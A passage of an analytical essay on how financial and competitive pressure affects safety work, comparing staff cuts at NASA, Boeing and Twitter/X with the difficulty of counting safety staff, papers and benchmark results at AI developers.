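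The figure of 0.97 is rough, with a standard error more than half its size. But when Rose compared each airline only with its own record, the estimated link became larger and more precise. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because well-managed airlines both earn more and have fewer crashes. The link looked strongest for smaller airlines, and for the largest she found no clear effect. One reason she offers is that the federal regulator may watch the largest airlines more closely and leave them less room to economise.

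Her data did not show a rise in accident risk after the government deregulated the airlines in 1978. A firm can face more competition without running short of money, and a shortage of money may be what harms safety.

Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, reported in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, found that airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below target. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7 per cent for every 10 per cent that profits differed from the target. If he is right, the most dangerous time is when a small saving could decide whether a company hits its target. For an AI developer, that might be the last week before a promised launch date.

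Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied injuries at 25,380 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation (about 22 per cent of its assets), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 per cent higher the following year, relative to the average. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by slightly more.

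Companies with a lot of debt may differ from others in ways that also cause injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked for sudden changes in cash unrelated to safety. A tax holiday in 2004 let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. The financial crisis hit companies whose loans happened to fall due in 2008. Swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil companies could spend on their other businesses. In general, injuries fell when companies received extra cash and rose when they lost it. The oil comparison covers only 150 workplaces at 19 companies, but any other explanation would have to account for all three events.

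The researchers argue that safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. A firm short of cash may cut even work that would make it money. Suppose programme D's $2 million benefit to the firm arrives five years after the firm spends the $1 million. A comfortable firm that can borrow at 5 per cent values that benefit at 2/1.05⁵, or about $1.57 million today, and keeps the programme. A struggling firm that has to pay 20 per cent values it at 2/1.2⁵, or about $0.80 million, and cuts the same programme.

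If too little money is bad for safety, more money should help, but probably only up to a point. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, used data from 264 departments of two multinational companies to argue that innovation is highest at a middling level of slack, because people with no slack can't experiment and people with too much keep working on projects that are failing. A safety team could similarly need some free time to invent new tests and some pressure to drop old ones. But the study measured innovation, not safety, so this is only an analogy.

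When business is good, companies have more money but also more pressure to produce. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examined American metal mines, whose revenue depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When prices rose, mines had more injuries and broke more safety rules, even though they were richer. When mines gained cash without their output becoming more valuable, injuries fell. The paper's explanation is that high prices make each hour spent on safety more expensive, because the mine could have spent it digging.

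AI developers in a boom may have more in common with these mines than with struggling airlines. A safety team's salaries can be a small part of what its work costs the company. If programme D costs $1 million in staff time but also delays a launch by two weeks, and each week of delay loses $1 million in sales, the total cost is $3 million. The firm gets back only $2 million, so it has a reason to cut or rush D even if it has plenty of cash. A developer can't answer this concern by pointing to its growing safety budget, because the budget doesn't include sales lost to delays.

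Some evidence suggests that competition can improve safety. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research in which firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms that misbehaved did worse in the market afterwards, but the effect was significant only where they faced competitive pressure, presumably because customers could go elsewhere. Customers of the New York and Chilean garages could also go elsewhere, but they left to find more lenient garages.

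### When competition spares safety

Competition is least likely to damage safety when an accident costs the firm a lot of money, people can see that it happened, and they can quickly tell who caused it. An emergency reactor shutdown meets all three conditions, because the owner starts losing revenue within the hour and the plant is easy to identify. The dirty car meets none of them, because its exhaust harms strangers a little at a time and no one with asthma can trace an attack to the garage that passed the car.

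AI developers face some harms of the first sort. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer will probably know within minutes whose product did it, and may switch to a rival the same day. This gives developers a commercial reason to test for such failures, and more rivals would strengthen that reason. The same is true of service failures and embarrassing answers to ordinary users. Safety staff who work on these problems probably have less to fear from competition than other safety staff do.

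Theft of a model's weights is a mixed case. The developer loses a valuable secret, so it will pay for some protection. But it may not notice the theft, and if the thieves use the model to attack hospitals, most of the damage falls on other people. A company that considers only its own loss could have fairly good security but much less than the public would want.

Now suppose someone uses a model to get past a difficult step in growing a pathogen. Nobody may ever hear of a failed attempt, and even after a successful one, investigators may take months to learn that he used an AI model. They may never establish which one, because he could have asked several the same questions. His victims are unlikely to be the developer's customers. A developer that dropped its biological testing would look no worse in the next quarter's results, and might look better because it launched sooner. This kind of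 work is much closer to programme B than to D, and is the work competition puts most at risk.

The private benefit of such work may be higher than this suggests. Large business customers may insist on it, and governments may punish a developer that neglects it. Talented researchers may refuse to join a company they consider reckless. The people who run a developer may also care about outsiders, and so count some of the benefit to them as the firm's own. Together these might raise programme B's value to the developer from $0.4 million to more than its $1 million cost. But if customers, officials and job applicants can't tell a thorough test from a token one, the developer can keep their approval with the token one, which makes the programme more like C.

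This is why weakening safety work may be more dangerous than cutting it. Journalists and former staff may notice if a developer disbands a safety team, but it is harder for them to see that the team now gets four days with each new model instead of four weeks. A release reviewer, like a Chilean inspector, also has an impatient client, in this case the manager who wants to launch. The manager can't take the model to another company's reviewer, but a developer that pays outside evaluators may be able to shop around for a lenient one.

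The Chilean researchers could compare the same car before and after a rival arrived, but an auditor at an AI developer can't do this because every model is new. If reviewers delay fewer launches after a competitor catches up, they may have become more lenient, or the models may have become better behaved. Shorter reviews are also ambiguous, because better software can speed up testing. For a stronger comparison, the auditor could give reviewers an older model's results again, with the names removed, and see whether they raise the same objections.

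What other developers do may matter as much. If every rival waits four weeks for its tests, a developer loses little by waiting too. If one starts launching after four days, the others must follow or lose customers, much as an honest garage loses drivers. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each local inspection market to a single firm, but that is hardly practical for AI and would sacrifice any other benefits of competition. A legal minimum for testing at all developers would be less drastic, but it would help only if somebody could check the quality of the tests. Chile already had intensive enforcement, and a firm could lose its concession for cheating.

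## What happened in other industries when safety staff were judged redundant?

Injury and inspection statistics can show what tends to happen when firms come under pressure, but they are less useful for understanding how a manager decides that particular safety staff are surplus. NASA, Boeing and Twitter all made that decision or came close to it, and their reasons can be compared with what followed.

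### NASA before Columbia

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. NASA responded by hiring many more people in safety, reliability and quality assurance. Nine years later it asked a team led by Christopher Kraft, a former director of its Johnson Space Center, how to run the shuttle more cheaply.

NASA's *Report of the Space Shuttle Management Independent Review Team* (1995) put the safety effort at as many as 4,000 people and more than $350 million. Kraft's team argued that managers were using it as a "safety shield" so that they could avoid decisions involving risk. Layers of checks diluted responsibility and generated unnecessary work, and they might even make the shuttle less safe because no individual felt answerable for it. The team wanted NASA to shrink the safety function "without reducing safety" and to hand daily operations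 to a single contractor. (Three of its six members were former executives of shuttle contractors.)

The team's main evidence was the shuttle's record. It had made more than 65 successful flights. An average flight had about ten faults, most of them trivial, yet technicians replaced about 150 packages of hardware before each launch. The team concluded that the shuttle was about as safe as the technology of the day allowed. In discussing the safety staff, the team did not say how many problems those staff had caught or missed.

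The shuttle had flown safely about 40 times in a row since Challenger, but a record of that length can't justify much confidence. Even if every flight had carried a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 40 safe flights in a row would have been 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent.

NASA gave most of the daily shuttle work to one contractor in 1996. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from about 30,000 people in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002. Those figures cover all workers, not just safety staff, and the decline began before Kraft's team met.

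Some people objected before anything went wrong. In 2000 the Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team (SIAT) concluded that the programme had diluted or removed valuable safety and quality oversight. It wanted NASA's safety staff to return to independent oversight instead of acting only as a "safety auditor". The first issue SIAT listed was that NASA needed enough staff to stop the processes critical to flight safety from eroding.

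In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers decided not to obtain them. The shuttle broke up during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, safety staff attended the meetings about the foam but did not raise questions independently. They also depended on the shuttle programme for funding, which made it harder to challenge.

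The accident is linked much more closely to the safety staff's lack of independence than to the cuts in their numbers. Foam had been coming off the shuttle's fuel tank since the early flights, long before the cuts, and managers had grown used to it. Safety staff were in the room, so the immediate problem was not a shortage of them. A thousand more people with the same funding and the same habit of deference might have made no difference. The cuts could still have contributed indirectly by leaving fewer people to investigate recurring faults, and the Board did trace part of the failure to earlier budget decisions.

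Kraft's team was therefore partly right. A large safety department can give a false sense of security, and NASA's seems to have done so. The team's mistake was to treat this as a reason to shrink the department without asking whether the remaining staff could stop a launch.

A better review would have picked a few recurring faults, such as the foam, and traced what the safety staff did about each, including whether they investigated it. It would also have established who could overrule them and who paid their salaries. Congress's auditors examined part of this in 1996, relying largely on interviews and a survey. GAO's *Space Shuttle* found that the programme's culture encouraged staff to discuss safety concerns, but seven years later the engineers did not get the pictures they wanted.

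### How an extra layer can reduce safety

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan made an argument similar to Kraft's, but more careful, about proposals to protect American nuclear sites by posting more guards.

The usual argument for redundancy is that if one reviewer misses a dangerous fault 10 per cent of the time, two reviewers who make their mistakes independently will both miss it only 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Sagan gave three reasons why the real figure can be much higher, and why an extra layer can even make a system less safe.

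In a common-mode error, a single cause defeats several layers of safety, or the new layer itself does the damage. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, a metal plate that the designers had added as a safety measure came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Each additional guard at a nuclear site is also another person who might help a thief. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, a site with five guards has about a 0.5 per cent chance of employing at least one who would, and a site with 50 has nearly a 5 per cent chance.

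Sagan called the next mechanism social shirking. People take less care because they expect somebody else to catch the problem. Suppose that each of the two reviewers relaxes and misses 40 per cent of faults. Even if their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same fault 16 per cent of the time, so the pair does worse than one careful reviewer who misses 10 per cent. The pair breaks even with the careful reviewer when each misses about 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 0.32 is roughly 0.1.

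The last mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risk because of the added protection. Each joint in Challenger's booster rockets had a second rubber seal behind the first. Some managers were reassured by this backup when they approved a launch in freezing weather, but the cold stiffened both seals.

All three could happen at an AI developer. Every extra tester with access to an unreleased model is another person who could leak it. Reviewers may skim test results that four other teams will also read, and executives may launch a riskier model because five teams have signed the form.

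Sagan described how redundancy can fail, not how often it does, and he did not conclude that it never works. His mechanisms give a manager grounds to remove a layer that shares its mistakes with the others or makes people careless, but not to remove one merely because it is the second or third. At NASA, fewer layers would have helped only if the remaining people had felt responsible and had the power to act on it, and the Columbia inquiry gives little reason to believe they would have.

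### Boeing's inspectors

At the start of 2019, Boeing employed just over 3,000 quality inspectors around Seattle. They typically provided a second check, signing off the tens of thousands of jobs that go into building an airplane. *Boeing revamps quality control*, a January 2019 Seattle Times article by Gates, reported that the company planned to eliminate thousands of checks and cut about 450 inspector positions that year, and perhaps as many again in 2020.

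Boeing had several reasons. New tools, such as an electronic wrench that signals when a nut is tight enough and keeps a record, made some mistakes less likely. Defects per airplane had fallen by 20 per cent between 2017 and 2018. Boeing's vice president of quality, who had come from the car industry, said that inspections were "at best 87 percent effective". According to an internal document, nobody would have to wait for an inspector if mechanics verified their own work.

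The 87 per cent figure is a bad argument for removing inspectors. If mechanics leave 100 defects and inspectors catch 87, 13 stay in the airplane. Without inspectors, the new tools would have to prevent 87 of the 100 defects to do as well, and a 20 per cent improvement would leave 80. Even if inspectors caught only half of all defects, the tools would have to prevent half. In practice the gap would have been smaller, because mechanics would catch some of their own mistakes and Boeing said it was dropping inspections only where defects were rare.

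The fall in defects was also hard to interpret, because the count depended on what inspectors wrote down. Their union said managers were pressing them to have defects fixed without recording them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers, had just confirmed a complaint that workers reworked some wiring after its final inspection and kept no record. Boeing called such cases isolated. They may have been, but a company that uses recorded defects to decide whether it needs inspectors has to be sure it isn't discouraging inspectors from recording them.

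The FAA had objected to earlier changes of this kind. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee's Inquiry into Boeing's Safety and Quality Practices* (2024) quotes letters that the agency sent to Boeing. In November 2017 the FAA told Boeing that it could not replace physical inspections with "verifications" based on data. In 2021 the FAA said it had found no process describing how Boeing justified removing mandatory inspections, and that Boeing had let production workers without the right training do inspectors' work. The subcommittee's majority staff wrote the memo and relied on whistleblowers for parts of it, but these objections come from the FAA's own letters.

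On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 over Oregon. The plan to cut 900 inspector jobs does not explain the blowout, because Boeing never made those cuts. Gates (2024) reported in *Boeing to add more inspectors and let airlines oversee factory work* that the company dropped them after union opposition and two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, which involved flight-control software. Boeing said it had also reinstated every check it removed under the plan, although a whistleblower told Senate staff that some processes still had no inspection. Boeing also said it had more inspectors by 2024 than in 2019.

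The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, found a different cause. Its report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), explains that workers removed the four bolts holding the plug in place and opened it so that others could repair some rivets. Boeing's rules required them to create a removal record, which would have led to an inspection once the plug was closed, but nobody created one. The plug was put back without its bolts, and no inspector checked it.

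Extra inspectors would not have helped unless somebody had told them that the door plug had been opened. The investigators blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight. Boeing's instructions for removing parts had caused trouble for at least ten years, and nobody with experience of opening a door plug was on duty. Fortune (2024) reported that an FAA review after the accident found that Boeing had failed 33 aspects of production at one plant. This is evidence of poor quality control in general, but it doesn't tie the blowout to the 2019 plan.

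Harm is more plausible in the case of the 787. Boeing began finding gaps in 787 fuselages in 2020, and it delivered almost no 787s between that autumn and August 2022. Inspectors might have caught some of the gaps earlier, but neither the Senate memo nor Gates's reporting shows whether the missing checks would have found them.

Boeing tested at least one of its changes well. When it gave mechanics a device to measure the gaps where the 787's wing meets its body, inspectors kept checking every airplane until the data showed few defects, and only then moved to occasional checks. The company could have done this for every inspection it wanted to drop, with someone outside production choosing the airplanes and recording what the inspectors found. It would also have needed to look at unusual jobs, because results from a job a mechanic has done 500 times with a smart wrench are a poor guide to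 what happens when a crew opens a door plug for the first time.

The FAA later tried something similar. From September 2025, it and Boeing issued airworthiness certificates for new airplanes in alternate weeks. After eight months the quality findings were comparable in both sets of weeks, and in 2026 the FAA returned the job to Boeing. This is much better evidence than a clean accident record, because the same factory was making the same models throughout. But factory workers may have been careful in every week because they knew about the comparison, and eight months of routine findings are weak evidence about rare failures.

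### Twitter after October 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022 and dismissed about half of its staff within days. He said the company was losing more than $4 million a day. This financial argument did not depend on any finding that the trust and safety staff, who write and enforce the rules on what users may post, were doing useless work. Yoel Roth, who ran the department at the time, said the first round removed only about 15 per cent of it. His successor, Ella Irwin, said in December that the company was relying more on automation and less on manual review. Musk cited company figures showing that users were seeing less hate speech than before.

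Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to find out what had changed at X by May 2023. According to X's answers, given in eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* (2024), trust and safety staff had fallen by 30 per cent worldwide and by 45 per cent in the Asia-Pacific region. The number of trust and safety engineers had fallen by 80 per cent. X had also become 20 per cent slower to respond to users' reports of hateful posts and 75 per cent slower to respond to reports of hateful direct messages.

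A department that lost a third of its people without enough automation to replace them would probably respond more slowly. The slower responses could also have other causes, such as a rise in the number of reports. Even so, there are few steps between the staff cut and slower responses, and the company could measure response times every day.

The evidence that the cuts increased hate speech is weaker. In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey and colleagues (2025) examined posts from the start of 2022 to June 2023 and found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50 per cent higher after the purchase than in the months before it, and that likes on hateful posts had doubled. This seems to conflict with Musk's claim, although his claim was about how often people saw such posts, not how many there were. But the increase began just before Musk took over, so the cuts can't have started it,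 and the researchers said they could not attribute it to any particular policy.

Too much else changed at X at the same time to isolate the effect of having fewer moderators. Musk had promised looser rules, which may have encouraged people to test them. The company also let banned users back, more than 62,000 of them worldwide according to press reports cited by eSafety, the Australian regulator. X told eSafety that it gave the Australian accounts it reinstated no additional scrutiny. If a returning user posts abuse, the cause could be the decision to readmit that user, the shortage of moderators or both.

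X could have separated these causes by making the cuts in some languages several months before others and comparing how quickly staff dealt with reports, how often they made the wrong decision and how many people saw a hateful post before it came down. Because the cuts were uneven, a rough version of this comparison is still possible. If response times got worse mainly in the Asia-Pacific region, where the company lost the most staff, that would strengthen the case against the cuts.

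### The cuts that nobody investigates

Accident reports give a very unrepresentative picture of cuts to safety staff. Investigators wrote hundreds of pages about Columbia and the door plug because there had been an accident, but when a company cuts its safety staff and no accident follows, there is no inquiry and usually no record that an outsider can read.

To judge whether cutting safety staff makes accidents more likely, a researcher has to compare organisations that made cuts with organisations that didn't. Suppose that 100 organisations cut their safety staff and five of them have a serious accident in the next ten years, while another 100 make no cuts and three of them have one. The accident rates are 5 per cent and 3 per cent, and with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance. A researcher who reads only the accident reports may decide that cutting is reckless, because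 five of the eight accidents followed cuts, while one who visits only the organisations that made cuts may decide that the staff were useless, because 95 of the 100 had no serious accident.

Knowing the outcome also distorts how people judge the decision. In 1975 experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who were told how a historical episode ended thought that ending had been more likely than people who weren't told did. Readers who come to the Kraft report after Columbia will find its confidence shocking. At the end of 2002 that confidence would have looked much better, because the shuttle had flown about 45 times since the report without losing a crew, while its workforce shrank. Someone could have sincerely said that NASA had tested the cuts and they had worked.

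Those 45 flights were too few to show whether the cuts had made the shuttle more dangerous. NASA would have needed more than 2,000 flights at each staffing level to reliably detect a doubling of the risk of disaster from 1 to 2 per cent a flight, and the shuttle flew only 135 times in total. A few years without a disaster are just as likely after cutting reserve capacity as after cutting overhead.

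Warnings given before an accident are better evidence than explanations given afterward, because the people who gave them did not know the outcome. The 2000 assessment of the shuttle and the FAA's letters to Boeing are both warnings of this kind. They still need some discounting, because review panels warn about many things that never happen, and journalists rarely go back to those reports. To judge how reliable warnings about staff cuts are, one would have to collect all of them, including those that no accident followed.

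To study safety staff cuts fairly, researchers would start with a list, drawn up before anyone knew the results, of organisations that had removed safety staff. They would follow all of them alongside similar organisations that had not. They would also have to choose outcomes that occur often enough to count, such as response times at X or defects found by a second inspection at Boeing, and then argue separately that these are related to the disasters people fear.

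## How many people work on safety at AI developers, and what do the counts show?

To follow AI developers in this way, a researcher would first need to know how many safety staff each one has. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked four developers for their numbers in early 2026, and they declined to give her any.

### The count of 373

Olson (2026) published what she called a rough estimate of 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees between them, so the share is at most 3.4 per cent. These figures come from the full version of her column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, which also appeared in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

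The numbers come from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work. It defined this work broadly to include security and users' mental health as well as alignment. It looked for safety staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and it counted fellows on temporary contracts and people who took part in bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws.

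The count of 373 could be too high or too low. It may include people who report bugs in the evenings, who aren't full-time staff and probably aren't among the 11,000 employees either. It could also easily miss safety researchers with no public profile.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all told Olson that the estimate was too low, but wouldn't supply their own numbers. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that 119 "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. This may well be true, because an engineer who builds misuse filters inside a product team might not have "safety" in their job title. But a company that did very little safety work could say the same, and outsiders can't tell which is the case while the company keeps its count private.

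Olson argues that a company's spending is the real measure of its commitment, but she estimates the number of people and gives no figures for safety spending. Two of her examples also suggest that a small team can matter a great deal, which is a reason not to judge work by how many people do it. About a dozen people, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which led to a Nobel Prize. One person was the main author of the long document that sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Olson herself treats these numbers as signs of how little the companies invest in such work.

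### How the definition changes the answer

Let D be the number of dedicated safety staff, f the fraction of their time that goes into safety, A the full-time equivalent of everyone else who does safety work, and N the total number of employees. The safety share is then

(f × D + A) / N.

Glass.ai's estimate corresponds to D = 373, f = 1 and A = 0. In the table, N is 11,000 throughout and the adjustments are invented for illustration.

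| Who counts | Full-time equivalent | Share of 11,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated staff, at 60 per cent of their time | 224 | 2.0 per cent |
| Dedicated staff, at all of their time | 373 | 3.4 per cent |
| Dedicated staff, plus 3,000 engineers at 5 per cent of their time | 523 | 4.8 per cent |
| Dedicated staff, plus 1,000 security and moderation staff | 1,373 | 12.5 per cent |

The highest share, 12.5 per cent, is about six times the lowest, 2.0 per cent, although the staff in the example and their work stay the same. A critic could quote the lower figure and a company spokesman the higher one, and both would be arithmetically correct.

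Whether to count security staff depends on the question. Someone worried about thieves copying a model's weights should count them, while someone worried about whether developers can control future models should leave most of them out. Adding the whole security department would count some people twice, because Glass.ai already included some security work. If the 1,000 were contractors, they would also have to be added to the total workforce, making the share 1,373 out of 12,000, or 11.4 per cent.

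Narrower definitions produce much smaller numbers. A public tally from 2025 that covered only teams doing technical safety research full time listed about 40 people at Anthropic, a third of Glass.ai's figure for the following year. Growth could explain some of the gap. The tally was partly guesswork, because its compiler inferred team sizes from what the companies said they were researching and what they had published.

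Counting safety staff by team name is simple but unreliable. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) describes a Financial Times report, disputed by OpenAI, that the company had dissolved its Preparedness team and moved senior staff to other teams. If a company dissolved a team in this way, the team's headcount would drop to zero even if everyone kept running the same tests.

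Job titles can also mislead in the other direction. In August 2026, Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* reported that OpenAI had advertised for a lead on "strategic narrative and impact" in its Intelligence and Investigations team. The hire would mainly shape how OpenAI explained its technical safety work, and the remaining uncertainties, to outsiders. A search for safety-related jobs might well include this one, but the job is mostly what Rae and Provan call demonstrated safety work.

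### What a headcount leaves out

Suppose two developers each need 20 people to test a new model for biological risks. If one hires them and the other pays an outside firm, only the first developer's safety headcount rises, although the tests may be identical.

Safety teams need computing power as well as people, and headcounts don't measure it. Ten researchers who can run a model for a month will learn more about it than ten who have to share one afternoon of spare capacity. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20 per cent of its computing power for safety research.

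A headcount also gives everyone the same weight, so a fellow on a six-month contract counts as much as an executive who can stop a launch. If a developer replaced three experienced reviewers with six new graduates, its safety headcount would rise by three, but the developer might be worse at spotting a faulty test.

Headcounts leave out work done by AI agents, and this omission is growing. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports, citing the prospectus, that Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. In the third quarter of that year, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures cover engineers in general, not safety staff specifically, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more useful work. Still, a safety engineer in 2026 can probably do far more work than one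 in 2024.

Headcount is a less reliable guide to safety staff's share of a company's work if AI tools help some staff more than others. Suppose the tools let safety staff do three times as much and everyone else ten times as much. Safety staff who made up 3.4 per cent of the company would then do only about 1 per cent of its work. This could happen if a programmer could quickly check whether new code ran but a release reviewer still had to read transcripts slowly. The tools could also help safety staff more than others, because agents can try thousands of ways of getting round a model's safeguards overnight.

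### Papers and job advertisements

Publications are easier to count than staff because anyone can look them up. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Finke used an AI model to estimate, from the titles alone, whether each item was about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell markedly at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023.

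The data are too weak to show that Anthropic is doing less safety work. In the comments on *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, a reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not collected. If Anthropic had gradually moved its safety writing there, the share of safety posts on its main site would have fallen even if its researchers were doing as much safety work as before. Finke agreed to add the blog to a later version. Finke had already suggested that the share might have fallen because people working on products such as Claude Code had started publishing more.

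Another commenter pointed out that developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, a problem that better data collection can't fix. Suppose a developer completes 20 safety papers and 80 capability papers in a year, and publishes 15 of the safety papers and five of the capability papers. Safety makes up 75 per cent of its published papers but only 20 per cent of those it completed. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers safety's share of its publications but doesn't reflect how it divides its effort on its main models.

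Companies may also keep safety research private. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of papers from the same three companies, cites commercial disadvantage as one reason, since competitors could use the results. The review counted a paper if it was on a company's website or if its first author worked there. A paper with a university researcher as first author and four Anthropic employees as co-authors would therefore count only if Anthropic posted it on its website.

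AI developers can differ greatly in how much of their research they publish. For generative AI research in general, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits Google DeepMind with 969 papers after adjusting for authorship, OpenAI with 64 and Anthropic with 62. Part of the gap exists because the first figure includes the rest of Google. But even a much larger company is unlikely to do 15 times as much research as either rival, so its choices about what to publish probably explain much of the difference. The number of papers is also a poor guide to their influence. In safety and reliability research, other researchers cite all three companies far more than they cite leading universities.

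Job advertisements show where a company wants to grow. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined the jobs that developers were advertising in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related work had grown from 17 to 31 per cent of open roles at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. Research made up only 12 per cent at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI.

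The study has no separate category for safety jobs, so these figures don't show whether companies are retreating from safety. Some safety jobs will be under research and others under engineering or policy. A category's share can also shrink while its number of openings grows. If a company advertised 20 research jobs out of 100 one year and 30 out of 300 the next, the research share would have halved while the number of research openings rose by half. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and 20 openings may belong to a large team or to one that doesn't exist yet.

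Differences in sales staffing make it hard to compare safety staff as a share of headcount between companies. Google's existing sales organisation sells DeepMind's models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have to hire their own salespeople. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind had equally large safety teams and equally large research departments, OpenAI's safety share would look smaller because its headcount includes salespeople.

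### When a safety score measures capability

Even a complete list of a developer's safety research wouldn't show that the research made models safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied whether models that did well on safety benchmarks, or standard tests, were safer in some distinct way or just more capable.

The researchers began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general capability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the test scores on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that best separated the models. This sum was each model's capabilities score, and it accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation across the tests. Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small model, scored −7.56, while the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

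The researchers then checked whether a safety test ranked the models in the same order as the capabilities score. They used Spearman's correlation, which, when no two models tie, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Imagine five models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A company that knew only the capability ranking could have guessed the safety ranking almost exactly.

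Scores on MT-Bench, in which an AI model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, had a 78.7 per cent correlation with capability. For Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public vote for the better of two answers, the figure was 62.1 per cent. Developers and researchers used both as tests of alignment with human preferences. But the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so the two alignment tests behaved much like more capability tests. Both had similarly high correlations with the computing power used in training, which suggests that a developer could raise its "alignment" score just by training a bigger model.

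Ren and colleagues found high correlations for many other safety benchmarks. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. Their correlations show that a developer could easily do this, but not that any particular developer did it on purpose.

One objection is that hardly anyone would use Chatbot Arena to find out whether a model is dangerous, because voters prefer helpful answers and more capable models tend to give them. That is a fair criticism of the test, but it also supports the researchers' complaint, because developers were describing work on such preferences as safety research.

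A safety property can be real even if it improves with capability. A model that understands instructions better may delete fewer files by mistake, which makes its users safer. The correlation only means that the developer might have got the same improvement without its safety team. A low correlation with capability also doesn't show that a test is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a test that ranked models at random would have a low correlation too.

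The range of models may also matter. When a study includes both tiny and very large models, the large ones will probably do better on almost any test that requires understanding the question. An auditor comparing a developer's two latest models is looking at a much narrower range, where safety training could explain more of the difference. The models in the study are also more than two years old, so its percentages are out of date. Its recommendation to publish every new safety benchmark with its correlation with capability is still easy to follow.

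The same confusion can inflate counts of people and papers. If 30 researchers spend a year improving a model's MT-Bench score, Glass.ai might count them as alignment staff and Finke's method might classify their papers as safety research, even though a larger model might have brought the same improvement without their work.

### What a headcount can support

A count that misses many people can still show a trend. Suppose a search of public profiles finds 60 per cent of a developer's safety staff each year. If the true number rises by half, from 200 to 300, the count also rises by half, from 120 to 180. The trend is reliable only if the search keeps finding the same proportion. If the developer gives its safety staff vaguer titles, the count will fall even if nobody has left. Anyone who repeats Glass.ai's count should therefore use the same definition and kinds of sources, and check whether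 any teams have been renamed.

Comparisons between developers are harder to defend, because they assume the search finds the same proportion of safety staff at each company. Anthropic's objection, if it is right, is a reason to doubt that, since a search of job titles will miss more safety staff at a company that spreads safety work across its teams than at one that keeps it in a single department.

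Reporting the number of safety staff alongside their share of all employees also helps. If a developer goes from 100 safety staff out of 2,000 employees to 150 out of 5,000, the number rises by half while the share falls from 5 to 3 per cent. The larger team can run more tests, so the falling share doesn't prove that the developer is neglecting safety. But if most of the new employees are building and launching models, each safety employee may have more to check.

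None of these counts measures how much the staff reduce risk. The 373 could include dozens of reviewers who sign summary pages without reading the transcripts, or none. The 3.4 per cent figure doesn't establish whether safety teams are bloated or far too small, because that depends on how much work there is and how well the staff do it. A change in the count is more useful because it can prompt specific questions. If a developer's safety staff fell from 120 to 80 under an unchanged definition, an auditor could ask which tests the missing 40 people used to run and who runs them now.

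## What have AI developers cut, merged and added?

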